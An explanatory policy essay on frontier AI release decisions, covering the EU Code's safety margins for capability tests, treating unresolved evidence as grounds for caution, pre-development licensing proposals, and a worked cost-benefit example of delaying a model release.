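For irreversible harms, the EU Code relies on stricter decisions before release, with companies adding a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that may fail. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it completes 50% of a set of laboratory tasks. A new model completes 35%, but better prompts have previously added up to ten percentage points, and planned updates might add eight. The company should treat the model as dangerous now because its score could reach 53%.

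Missing evidence can also count against a release. Under the Code, a company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The imaginary company handled Heron this way in January. A failed or unfinished test then leads to stronger safeguards, when it might otherwise have been taken as reassurance.

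Both rules still depend on someone identifying the danger in advance. A company can add a margin only to a test it already has, such as one for biological weapons. The Centre for Future Generations would go further and have governments decide which systems are too risky to build, and require guarantees before development starts. That could prevent theft and accidents during testing. But regulators would have to judge a system before it existed, which takes even more prediction than testing a finished model.

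### What waiting costs

Delaying a model's release also delays its benefits. OpenAI objected to making the government's GPT-5.6 process permanent because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. If criminals can already get similar help from another model, holding back a new one may hurt defenders more than attackers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts longer waits for new products and argues that monitoring costs will make it harder for smaller companies to build frontier models.

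Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $200 million a month, and the disaster people fear would cost $100 billion. A two-month delay costs $400 million, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who expects a reduction of 1 point would wait, while someone who expects 0.1 points would release the model. Neither could easily prove the other wrong, because nobody has records of similar disasters from which to estimate the chance.

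Deciding whether to release a model or wait is easier when people can reverse the harm it might cause. A small trial is much less disruptive than a full delay, and it produces evidence about how often the model fails. The case for waiting is strongest when a single failure could kill many people and the delay would produce new evidence, such as results from an unfinished test, rather than only postpone the same decision.
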